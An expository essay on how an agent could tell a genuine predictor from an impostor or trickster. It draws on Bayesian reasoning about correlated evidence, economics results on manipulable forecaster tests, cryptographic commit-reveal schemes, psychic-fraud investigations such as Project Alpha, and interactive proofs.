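When witnesses at a line-up all pick the same suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt never reaches 95%, and each agreeing witness after the third lowers it. Honest witnesses are often wrong, so ten of them at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about 0.14% of the time. At a biased line-up, ten would agree about 35% of the time. So when ten witnesses agree, the line-up was probably biased, and agreement at a biased line-up is not evidence of guilt.

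A reply on Columbia University's statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, criticizes Gunn and colleagues for having no data on real line-ups and suggests that their result may depend heavily on an assumption of independence. This is a fair criticism of the police example, because the model assumes that witnesses are independent of each other given whether the line-up is fair or biased, and that bias is all or nothing. One commenter on the reply also doubted that real cases ever have enough witnesses for the effect to appear. These objections don't undermine the general point that a small chance of a shared fault can dominate when all the evidence agrees.

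Software engineers have reached a similar result for safety systems that pass every test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows each test result to depend on the one before. A program that fails 10% of the time will pass 100 independent tests in a row about three times in 100,000. If the results are perfectly correlated, the program passes either all the tests or none, so it has a 90% chance of passing 100 in a row, or even a million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that a cautious assessor who begins with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as the successes accumulate. In some cases, a series with no failures supports the software less than a series with a few.

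Agreement among several advisers proves less if their mistakes are related. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the variables that produce the errors, this happens on one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 67. An agent that asks a panel of similar AI models whether a predictor is genuine shouldn't put too much weight on a unanimous yes.

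### When this applies to predictors

The line-up result also applies to predictors when a trick is more likely than real ability to produce the observed record. If real predictors are right 99% of the time and cheats are always right, the probability that the stranger is a real predictor falls slowly, from 0.084% after 16 successes to 0.037% after 100. It falls much faster if the stranger claims to be right 75% of the time. A predictor with that accuracy would get 20 out of 20 only about once in 315 attempts, so a perfect run should make the agent suspect a trick.

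How much a long record proves also depends on the trick. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test still carries a little information about the truth, confidence falls at first but eventually climbs back towards certainty, because enough weak evidence adds up. A longer record doesn't help the agent in this way against a conjuror who changes the box. It is good evidence against an impostor who only hides failures, though, so an agent that has ruled out other tricks should value it.

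So far the trick has been infallible, which leads to an odd result. One wrong forecast would rule it out completely, and a stranger with 99 correct forecasts out of 100 would be almost certainly genuine. No sensible agent should accept that, because a cheat can make mistakes on purpose. Suppose that one cheat in a hundred does so, and is wrong 1% of the time, just like a real predictor. That kind of cheat has a prior of one in 100,000, ten times the prior of a genuine predictor. After 99 correct forecasts and one error:

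- always-right cheat: ruled out
- cheat with deliberate errors: 91%
- genuine predictor: 9%

If the stranger had a perfect score of 100, the probability that they were a genuine predictor would be about 0.04%. One mistake makes them more than 200 times as believable, so a cheat who understands the agent's reasoning has a strong reason to make one on purpose. The mistake is reassuring only while few cheats do this. If half of them did, the same record would give a probability of only 0.2% that the stranger is genuine.

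### Can such an agent ever learn?

An agent that suspects a better trick each time a predictor's record improves can still be persuaded that the predictor is real, as long as it doesn't start with a prior of zero. Jaynes rejects a zero prior for extrasensory perception as "too dogmatic", because no amount of evidence could ever move it. A prior of one in a million can move, provided that the evidence helps distinguish real ability from trickery. Jaynes does accept that people who reason perfectly well can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth, and such an agent might disbelieve a real Omega in the same way.

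Jaynes's example is meteorites. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore. Then, in April 1803, thousands of stones fell on L'Aigle in Normandy, and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to investigate. *L'Aigle Meteorite Fall of 1803* (Ybarra, 2018) describes how he questioned witnesses, considered their possible biases and compared the stones with the local rock. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Didn't Believe in Meteorites Until 1803* reports that he also visited local foundries, factories and mines and found nothing like the stones. Biot thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that witnesses from such different walks of life had all colluded.

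Biot collected more reports, but he also tested the rival explanations. If the stones had come from a local quarry or foundry, they would have looked like its products, and if the witnesses had invented the story, they would have had to agree on it first. Each check made one of these explanations less probable. The prior probability of meteorites had also been rising. The physicist Ernst Chladni had proposed in 1794 that small bodies were scattered through the solar system, and as Ybarra notes, astronomers found the first two asteroids in 1801 and 1802. An agent could likewise become more open to Omega by learning that predictors of that kind are possible.

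The other example is from Jaynes's own work with a student, G. L. Bretthorst, on a new way of extracting frequencies from noisy signals, such as those in nuclear magnetic resonance experiments. Jaynes thought that people would have immediately believed a claim of 50% better resolution. The real improvement was by orders of magnitude, and when they said so, their colleagues found it easier to believe that they were charlatans. They won people over by publishing many worked analyses and by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing, where a trick that depends on carefully selected data would fail.

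The same approach would work on the stranger in the three-hypothesis calculation. The table shows how the probability that the stranger is genuine depends on how probable a trick was before the forecasts began.

| Probability of a trick before the forecasts | Genuine after 40 successes | Genuine after 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 40% | 27% |
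| 1 in 10,000,000 | 87% | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Making tricks harder (moving down the table) helps enormously, while collecting more forecasts (moving right) does slight harm. An agent with limited resources should therefore stop collecting forecasts fairly early and use the rest of its resources to make tricks harder.

An agent can't easily tell which row of the table applies to it. Suppose it starts by putting the probability of a trick at one in 1,000 and carries out two inspections, each of which would miss 1% of tricks. If the inspections are independent, the probability of an undetected trick falls to about one in 10 million, and 40 correct predictions then make the stranger 87% likely to be genuine. But if the tricks that get past one inspection also get past the other, the second adds nothing, and the stranger is only 6% likely to be genuine.

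## Can a statistical test tell a real forecaster from an ignorant one?

Suppose a stranger has to commit to each forecast before the event, cannot influence the outcome, and has to publish the whole record, so that every kind of trickery is practically impossible. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could still try to pass by choosing forecasts to suit the test. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, usually imagining an expert who wants to be hired. Their main result is that if a test passes every forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are, someone entirely ignorant can pass it too. But this result gives Omega's imitators little help, because Omega claims so much more than an ordinary forecaster.

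### Calibration without knowledge

One dry day does not refute a 70% forecast of rain, so the usual test for forecasters who give probabilities is calibration. It checks whether rain fell on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that anyone who knows the true probabilities and reports them will pass in the long run. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

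An easier test helps show how an ignorant forecaster can pass. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a tester who compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The ignorant forecaster says 50% on the first day and keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. When the total is below zero, the next forecast is 100%, and when it is above zero, the next forecast is 0%. After the first day, the forecaster is therefore always predicting, with complete certainty, that tomorrow will be like today. The total is +0.5 or −0.5 after every day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather was.

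Calibration is harder to fake because it checks each figure separately, and copying yesterday's weather fails badly when the weather changes often. Any fixed rule can fail. If rain fell whenever the rule gave less than 50%, and only then, every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by randomising its forecasts, because the weather can depend on every past forecast but not on a random draw that hasn't been made yet.

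Hart measures the calibration error over T days as

K = Σ (n_d / T) × |r_d − d|

where the sum runs over the figures *d* that the forecaster uses, n_d is the number of days with forecast *d*, and r_d is the share of those days on which it rained. Hart proves that N³ days are enough for an ignorant forecaster to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N. An error of 10 percentage points takes 1,000 days. Getting down to one point with this guarantee takes a million days, or about 2,700 years, so a short test has somewhat more bite than the long-run result suggests. But real forecasters also need time for luck to even out, and a tester who demands very small errors early on will reject them too.

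### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass many tests besides calibration. The result covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, using only the forecasts and the outcomes. If such a test has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster can have about a 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes by choosing forecasts at random in a particular way. Economists call such a test manipulable.

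The proof treats the test as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

1. The forecaster chooses forecasts and an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses the outcomes. The forecaster wins by passing the test and nature wins if the forecaster fails. Both may randomise.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew nature's strategy. Even a randomised strategy gives each outcome a definite probability, so the forecaster could simply report those probabilities. By assumption, the test passes truthful forecasters at least 95% of the time.
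3. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without knowing nature's strategy. There must be a single randomised strategy that wins about 95% of the time against everything nature could do.
4. Nature could choose any particular sequence of outcomes, so this strategy passes on all of them.

In symbols, with the forecaster choosing the forecasts and nature the outcomes:

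max over forecasts of min over outcomes of P(pass) = min over outcomes of max over forecasts of P(pass) ≥ 0.95

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which would be a fallacy in most settings. Hart compares it to concluding that someone is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. The step is valid here because both sides can randomise and, once the forecaster rounds the forecasts, each side has only finitely many options.

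*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of cheating that needs no game theory. Suppose a tester watches ten coin tosses and passes any forecaster who gave the observed sequence a higher probability than a fair coin would. A fair coin gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The impostor picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. Since 1/1,023 is slightly more than 1/1,024, the impostor fails only if the excluded sequence comes up, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024 however biased the coin is.

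Later work extended the theorem to longer tests. Olszewski and Sandroni proved it for tests with no deadline, which can reject a forecaster at any point but only on the basis of predictions about the period up to then. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended it to testers who see an infinite record, for all tests of period-by-period forecasts that meet a mild technical condition. Some tests that violate the condition are exceptions, but Shmaya's proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice, and such a test would be hard to use in practice.

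The theorem gives an impostor limited practical help. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) points out that these results prove a cheating strategy exists without showing how to construct it. Researchers have found explicit methods for calibration, but an impostor who faces an unfamiliar test may not find one. The impostor also has to know the test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single ignorant strategy has a guaranteed chance of passing every test of this kind. Keeping the test secret therefore helps, but choosing it at random does not if the impostor knows the odds of each test being chosen.

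### Why bold claims are easier to refute

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the test would pass a truthful forecaster under every possible probability law. One of those laws is a fair coin, for which the best possible forecast is 50% every time. The tester has to accept as an expert anyone who gives that forecast, even though it states the correct odds without predicting individual outcomes, as Omega is supposed to do. A predictor who claims to be right about individual choices 99% of the time has to name a choice every time, so the agent can reject one who won't.

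This breaks the proof at its second step. If nature tosses a fair coin, the true probability is 50%, and a predictor who may only say 1% or 99% can't report it. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem does not hold when the probabilities must stay a fixed distance away from 50%. It still applies if the probabilities must all lie between, say, 40% and 60%.

Boldness also makes the test much shorter. The next table shows roughly how many forecasts are needed to keep the risk of failing a real predictor and the risk of passing a guesser down to about 5% each. The figures assume that players take one box half the time and that a guesser can't anticipate which players will do so.

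| What the stranger claims | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | 5 |
| Right 75% of the time | 40 |
| Right 60% of the time | 270 |
| Right 51% of the time | 27,000 |
| Knows the true probabilities, which may be 50% | No number is enough |

Five correct forecasts out of five would be enough to favor the first claim over guessing, but not to rule out trickery or overcome a very low prior. The modest claims are more of a problem because EDT recommends taking one box even at 51% accuracy. An impostor who claims that accuracy could cost an EDT agent $1,000, and the agent would need tens of thousands of forecasts to detect the false claim.

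The even split between choices is essential, because an impostor who always predicts the common choice does well when the split is lopsided. Economists call a test nonmanipulable if every cheating strategy has a high chance of failing on at least one pattern of outcomes, but that pattern may never occur. An agent that wants to expose a guesser therefore has to make sure the players' choices are hard to guess.

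### Calibrated forecasts that conceal information

A vague forecaster is not necessarily an ignorant one. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study experts who know the true probabilities but profit from influencing what the listener does. In their example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. They compare three sets of forecasts over the same ten days:

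| Forecaster | Figures used | Rain on those days | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% and 20% | 4 of 5 and 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Coarse | 60% and 40% | 3 of 5 and 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Extreme | 100% and 0% | 4 of 5 and 1 of 5 | No |

The coarse forecaster has mixed some of the days that deserved 80% with some that deserved 20%, in proportions that make the averages match the forecasts. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, this kind of mixing is the only distortion a calibrated forecaster can introduce, so an expert can be vaguer than the truth but can't exaggerate. They apply the result to a financial platform whose users spend less time on it when the forecasts are precise, and find that the platform may do better by making them less precise.

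Ignorant experts can stay calibrated too, but Jain and Perchet find that informed ones can gain more by choosing their forecasts strategically. So a good calibration score doesn't establish ability or candour. A predictor who could foresee an agent's choices almost perfectly might pose as a mediocre one for years if it benefited from doing so.

### Asking for a complete theory

A tester can also get around Sandroni's theorem by requiring the expert to state a complete theory at the start, instead of asking only for forecasts. The theory must give a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including histories that will never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test of such theories can be nonmanipulable, and *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one explicitly.

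Their test starts from a fixed list of outcome sequences, chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of a sequence on the list. Roughly, it rejects a theory if the real outcomes match a listed sequence for much longer than was likely under the theory. If the theory is correct, such a long match is practically impossible, so the theory passes. But the test uses the same list for every theory, and an ignorant expert who picks a theory at random will fail on a very large set of outcome sequences.

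"Large" has a topological meaning here, and a set that is large in this sense can still be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that if the tester has any finite number of hypotheses about how the outcomes arise, an ignorant expert can choose theories that are nearly certain to pass the test under all of them. In another paper, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), they show that if the tester places no restriction on the theories, an ignorant expert can avoid exposure for any number of periods fixed in advance, so the test might eventually catch the impostor, but the agent can't know when.

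Using this test on Omega also has a more basic problem. Omega is supposed to examine each player before making a forecast. A real predictor that works this way might have no theory to hand over before it has seen the players, so the test would reject it.

### Narrowing the possibilities

A tester who knows something about the subject can rule out some probability laws in advance. Pomatto works out when this knowledge is enough to defeat ignorant forecasters, and shows that if any test can do so in finite time, a simple comparison can too. The tester imagines a Bayesian who doesn't know which of the remaining laws is true and learns from the outcomes. A forecaster passes if the observed outcomes were more probable under the forecaster's law than under the Bayesian's predictions.

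For example, suppose everyone agrees that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and the expert has to name it at the start. The Bayesian begins by treating every bias as equally likely. If 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the outcomes are nearly nine times as probable under a named bias of 70% as under the Bayesian's predictions, but more than 400 times less probable under a named bias of 50%. Any figure between about 60% and 79% would pass, so an impostor could still pass by luck. After 10,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads, the figure would have to be within about 1.4 percentage points of 70%.

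This works because every permitted expert has to stick to one number, so an undecided Bayesian who keeps revising the forecast doesn't look like any of them. The test of bold predictors works for the same reason. Someone who can't tell whether a player will take one box or two would say 50%, and bold predictors aren't allowed to give that answer.

If the assumption is wrong, however, the tester will reject real experts. Someone who knew that the coin was wearing down and its bias was drifting would fail the test for saying so. Relaxing the assumption can also bring the problem back. Sandroni and Shmaya consider forecasters who may start out unsure of the bias and update as the tosses come in, which allows an ignorant forecaster to make exactly the same forecasts as a Bayesian. They prove that if a test of such forecasters uses a finite amount of data and real experts are likely to pass it,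 the test is manipulable. A nonmanipulable test exists only if the record is infinite.

### Setting forecasters against each other

An agent with two supposed predictors can compare them using cross-calibration, a test proposed in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008). The test is applied separately to each combination of forecasts. Suppose one expert often gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise in periods when the other gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the disagreement continues, at least one expert will fail the test.

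An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the rival does. To pass against an informed rival, an ignorant expert must keep its forecasts close to the true probabilities from some point on. Feinberg and Stewart prove that any given strategy can do this only for a topologically small set of probability laws. A stricter version of the test can sometimes fail an ignorant expert even when the rival is ignorant too, but it also fails some experts who know the true probabilities.

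*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein) shows that a tester comparing two experts can identify the informed one to any desired precision within a fixed time. But *On comparison of experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) explains that this guarantee assumes one of the two is informed, and that the other can avoid detection by making very similar forecasts. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's own test never prefers an ignorant expert to one who knows the truth, but it is sometimes inconclusive.

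A genuine second predictor is hard to find for the comparison. If genuine predictors are one in a million, the stranger's rival is almost certainly a fake too, and comparing two fakes may only show which one guesses better. If two impostors agreed on their forecasts beforehand, there would be no disagreement to test. Comparison is more promising for ordinary forecasting, where a competent rival is easy to hire.

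### Contracts that the ignorant refuse

Olszewski and Sandroni show that the same theorem rules out the simplest way for an agent to offer terms that only a real predictor would accept, which is to pay a fee at the start and impose a penalty if the forecasts later fail a test. If the terms are good enough for every informed expert, an ignorant one will accept them too, because he can fake forecasts that carry practically the same risk of the penalty. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because the fee has to rise with it to keep the informed experts interested.

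*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) avoids this problem by using two experts. It scores them with the Brier score, which measures accuracy by the squared error of a forecast. Each expert receives the difference between the two scores plus a small bonus. Suppose the contract pays $100 for each point of difference and a bonus of $10. For a yes-or-no event, an expert who reports probability *p* when the true probability is *q* can expect to lose $200 × (*p* − *q*)² to a truthful rival, before the bonus.

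An expert who knows the truth expects to make at least $10. An impostor who knows only that the chance of rain is either 20% or 80% can best limit the worst-case loss by saying 50%. Against an informed rival, that forecast loses $18, for a net loss of $8, so a cautious impostor would refuse to take part. The method needs only one event, but it depends on each impostor fearing that the other expert is real. Two impostors who agree to give the same forecast would each collect $10.

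Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that one expert can be enough if expertise means being able to learn the probabilities. Most of this literature assumes that experts already know them, but Whitmeyer and Zhang's expert may know no more than a charlatan at the start. Under their contract, the expert receives a fee, predicts that a particular outcome won't happen, and pays a penalty if it does.

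In their example, there are two possible outcomes and two possible models of the world, each of which gives a different outcome a probability of 75%. The expert can run a pilot study that identifies the right model 75% of the time. Someone who considers the models equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty without the study and a 37.5% chance with it. Suppose the penalty is $1,000, the fee is $450 and the study costs $50:

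- charlatan: $450 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$50
- expert: $450 − 0.375 × $1,000 − $50 = $25

The expert accepts the contract, while the charlatan refuses it. An expert who is already confident in one of the models sees little enough risk of the penalty to accept even without the study, but an overconfident charlatan does too. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and also deter charlatans regardless of what they believe.

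This version of expertise fits Omega rather well, since Omega is supposed to examine a player and learn what they will choose. An agent could offer a stranger a fee to examine it and name in a sealed note the choice it won't make, with a penalty for being wrong. A charlatan who thinks the agent could easily go either way should decline. One who has read that most people take one box, or who sincerely but wrongly believes in their own powers, would probably sign. So might one who expects to disappear before the penalty is due. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski accept that some impostors will get through, and design contracts that limit the harm they can do.

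## Which test procedures rule out trickery?

Statistical tests of forecasters assume that the forecasts came before the events and that nobody interfered with either. An agent that meets a stranger with two boxes can't assume this, so it has to run the game itself. Most of the tools it needs already exist in cryptography and in tests of people who claim psychic powers.

### Sealing the forecast

The predictor must fix its forecast before the player chooses and keep it secret until afterward, because a player who knew the forecast could do the opposite. A cryptographic hash function can serve as a digital sealed envelope. It turns any document into a short string of characters called a hash. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the document or find two documents with the same hash. The predictor publishes the hash of its written forecast before the choice and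 the forecast itself afterward. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches.

Newcomb's problem has only two possible forecasts, so a player could hash "one box" and "both boxes" and see which result matched the published hash. The predictor therefore attaches a long random number, called a salt, to the forecast and publishes the hash of the two together. With a 128-bit salt, a player trying to uncover the forecast by trial and error would face more than 10^38 possibilities. The predictor reveals the salt along with the forecast.

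The agent should choose the hash function. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (November 2007), Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a hash and announced that it belonged to a document naming the next president. They had prepared 12 documents with that hash, each naming a different person, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. They used MD5, an old hash function, and could make two documents match in under two days with a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary computer. After the election, they could have revealed only the document that named the winner.

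Kelsey and Kohno had described this kind of fraud two years earlier in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*. They imagine a newspaper advertisement in which "Nostradamus" publishes an MD5 hash as proof that he knows future share prices. Once the prices are public, he writes them down and adds filler text so that the document has the hash he already published. An agent can prevent both frauds by insisting on a hash function for which nobody knows how to find two documents with the same hash.

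### The game, step by step

A hash proves when the predictor made a forecast, but not that it made only one. An impostor could file "one box" and "both boxes" separately and reveal whichever turned out to be right. The agent also has to protect the boxes and the players, so a full test might go like this:

1. The agent recruits players who have no connection with the stranger, from groups that split about evenly between the two choices. This removes confederates and lopsided base rates.
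2. The stranger examines each player without speaking to them, and has no contact with them afterward. This prevents the stranger from asking about their plans and makes steering much harder.
3. The stranger files a single hash in a public register, under a game number that the agent has assigned. Nobody can delete or replace an entry, so the stranger can't file opposite forecasts or hide failures.
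4. The stranger hands the sealed boxes to a third party, who keeps them until the player has chosen. This prevents the stranger from changing the contents.
5. The player opens an instruction that the agent has just drawn at random. Half of the instructions say "choose freely", and the rest tell the player what to take, according to a private coin toss.
6. After the player chooses, the third party opens the boxes and the stranger reveals the forecast and salt. If the stranger fails to reveal them, the game counts as a miss.
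7. Only then does the agent announce which choices the coin dictated.

The coin is meant to catch tricks the agent hasn't thought of. Someone who understands people should be able to predict their free choices but not a coin toss, while a conjuror who can change the boxes will be right either way.

| What the stranger does | Score on free choices | Score on dictated choices |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts people with 99% accuracy | 99% | 50% |
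| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Changes the forecast and the box after the choice | 100% | 100% |
| Steers players after sealing the box | Above 50% | 50% |
| Foresees everything, including the coin | 99% | 99% |

A predictor of people would correctly predict 20 dictated choices in a row about once in a million attempts. If the stranger does it, information has probably leaked, and the agent can conclude this without knowing how. The control can't expose steering, so the players have to be out of the stranger's reach. It would also wrongly incriminate an Omega that really could foresee coin tosses. The agent could investigate that possibility, but it would be sensible to suspect the register or the third party first.

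The agent also has to count everyone it tests. If 1,024 guessers each ask for a ten-game trial, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. One person using 1,024 names would have the same chance. The agent can guard against this by ignoring the first perfect score and retesting whoever achieved it.

### Project Alpha

The magician James Randi showed what can happen when subjects have too much control over a test. In 1979 the aircraft executive James McDonnell gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers. Randi sent it two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, who posed as psychics. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha* reports that the laboratory chose only these two from 300 applicants. Anyone who picks the most impressive applicants will tend to pick the best cheats, which helps explain the laboratory's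 choice.

The CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983) includes a Washington Post article about the hoax, which lasted through more than 120 hours of experiments. In one of them, the researchers gave Edwards pictures in stapled envelopes and left him alone in a room to concentrate. He pulled out the staples, looked at the pictures and put the staples back, but dropped one in the dark and couldn't find it. When the researchers were about to open that envelope, he asked to feel it once more and announced what was inside. He then ripped it open himself so that nobody would notice the missing staple, and the researchers scored it as a success.

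The pair also appeared to bend metal. The laboratory labelled its spoons and keys with paper tags on loops of string. According to Randi, quoted in The Skeptic's Dictionary, the magicians swapped the tags after the researchers had measured the objects, so that a spoon seemed to have changed shape. When the researchers changed an experiment and the magicians' trick no longer worked, the magicians invented a new one or complained of "bad vibrations" and asked to stop.

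Randi had warned the laboratory about much of this. While running the hoax, he sent the researchers 22 letters, suggested specific ways to catch the tricks, and offered to attend at his own expense. His advice included putting only one object on the table at a time and never letting the subjects change the procedure. The laboratory's director, the physicist Peter Phillips, was confident he could manage without help, and at one point he was 80% sure the powers were real. In August 1981 the laboratory showed a video of the pair at a parapsychology convention, where colleagues reportedly laughed at it. Once the researchers adopted stricter controls, the apparent powers vanished, and the laboratory stopped working with the two men in 1982.

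Phillips (2015), in *The Project Alpha Papers*, objects that most accounts leave out these later experiments, in which nobody cheated and nothing psychic happened. He adds that the laboratory never claimed to have proved anything. But he acknowledges that words like "apparently" went into its first paper only after he had talked to Randi and heard a rumor about the hoax. His complaint about the publicity seems fair. For an agent trying to avoid being fooled, though, it matters more that scientists watched for about two years without exposing the tricks, while fairly simple precautions stopped them.

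The CIA's document argues that the scandal should not affect a secret government project on psychic powers, because that project had an on-site monitor and its participants were "known to have extremely high ethical standards". The monitor is a real precaution, but the participants' reputation offers little protection, since Soal also had a good reputation while he was altering his telepathy scores.

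Phillips also describes a disagreement about how suspicious researchers should be. Martin Gardner thought they should treat anyone who claims psychic ability as a likely cheat from the start, and watch them with hidden cameras. Phillips thought this was disrespectful and that the university's ethics committee would have objected. The sociologist Harry Collins suggested challenging magicians to produce the same effects under the same rules. Before testing any supposed predictor, an agent could offer a prize to any magician who can get a high score under its protocol. If someone wins, the agent has found a flaw in the protocol for the modest cost of the prize.

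### The Transparent Psi Project

Fraud can come from participants, like Randi's magicians, or from a researcher, like Soal. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to guard against both kinds of fraud, as well as ordinary mistakes. It repeated a 2011 study in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people could sense the future. Bem's participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen would hide an erotic picture, and were right in 53.07% of 1,560 attempts.

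Before collecting any data, Kekecs and colleagues had 29 experts review the design, 15 of whom accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 of whom rejected it. After two rounds of changes, the panel agreed that the procedure was secure. The main precautions were:

- The computer picked the winning curtain at random after each guess, so no participant could find out the answer in advance.
- The software ran on a central server, where local researchers could not alter it.
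- The server sent the results directly to a public archive that keeps every earlier version, so any later change would leave a trace.
- The analysis counted every completed guess, even from people who left early, so nobody could improve the overall score by quitting while ahead.
- Experimenters had to submit a video of themselves running a practice session correctly, and outside auditors checked the software, the data and the videos.

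Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, whose 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures were right 49.89% of the time. The design had a better than 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51%, but would probably have missed one of 50.2%. Testing Omega's much bolder claim under equally strict procedures would take far fewer games.

As far as anyone knows, nobody tried to cheat in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the precautions would have stopped a skilled impostor. The auditors also weren't fully independent, because two of the three worked at a university that ran one of the test sites. Agreeing on the rules in advance is probably the most useful part for an agent to copy, because a stranger who has approved the rules will find it harder to blame "bad vibrations" after failing.

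Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedures with 26,483 people and added a control much like the dictated choices. In some runs, a random number generator made the guesses instead of a person. It scored close to 50% throughout, which suggests that the equipment wasn't biased. The people did no better, although their results had one odd feature:

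| Study | Guesses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

The first study's low score led Walleczek and colleagues to run a second, to test whether people really do slightly worse than chance. It seemed to confirm that they do, since luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme only 1.3% of the time. The third and largest study found no such effect. The researchers think a statistical fluke is more plausible than a real effect, which is a good reason for an agent to repeat even a well-run test before relying on it.

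### Checking an oracle that may lie

When the questions are mathematical, an agent has an even better way to deal with an untrusted oracle, which is to check its answers. If an oracle says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the agent only has to multiply. Blum and Kannan (1989) developed a general approach called program checking in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. A checker tests an untrusted program's answer to a particular question, often by asking the program related questions. It almost always approves the answer if the program is always correct, and almost always reports a fault if that particular answer is wrong.

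A liar, unlike a faulty program, might change its answers to fit the questions it has already heard. Interactive proofs take this into account. They involve a prover, which may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, which has much less power but can ask unpredictable questions.

The usual example involves graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. An oracle can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by stating the right renaming. It is less obvious how it could prove that they are different. Suppose the first graph joins four points in a row, A–B, B–C and C–D, and the second is a star that joins A to each of the others. The agent tests the oracle like this:

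1. It secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. It renames the points at random and shows the oracle the result, such as C–A, C–B and C–D.
3. The oracle says which graph the agent started with.

Here C touches every other point, so the agent must have started with the star. *Relativistic quantum cryptography* (2015) explains that an all-powerful prover can always answer correctly when the graphs differ, because it can try every renaming. Suppose instead that the second graph was B–D, D–A and A–C, which is another row of four, and the oracle falsely claims that it differs from the first. If the agent shows the oracle C–B, B–A and A–D, that row could equally well have come from either graph. However clever the oracle is, it has to guess, so its chance of passing each round is at most 1/2, the bound that *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* gives. Its chance of passing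 20 rounds is about one in a million.

The agent could compare graphs with four points itself, but the method also works for graphs too large for it to compare. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) discusses using this method to test machines that supposedly solve problems beyond ordinary computers. Interactive proofs also exist for every problem in a class called PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

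Researchers have started to use these methods with AI. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains weak verifiers to question stronger provers about 10,000 small graphs and about computer code. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives language-model agents tasks that include proving that two graphs are different. In its interactive tasks, the prover must commit to a message before the verifier draws the random numbers used to test it, just as the stranger must file a forecast before the agent draws an instruction.

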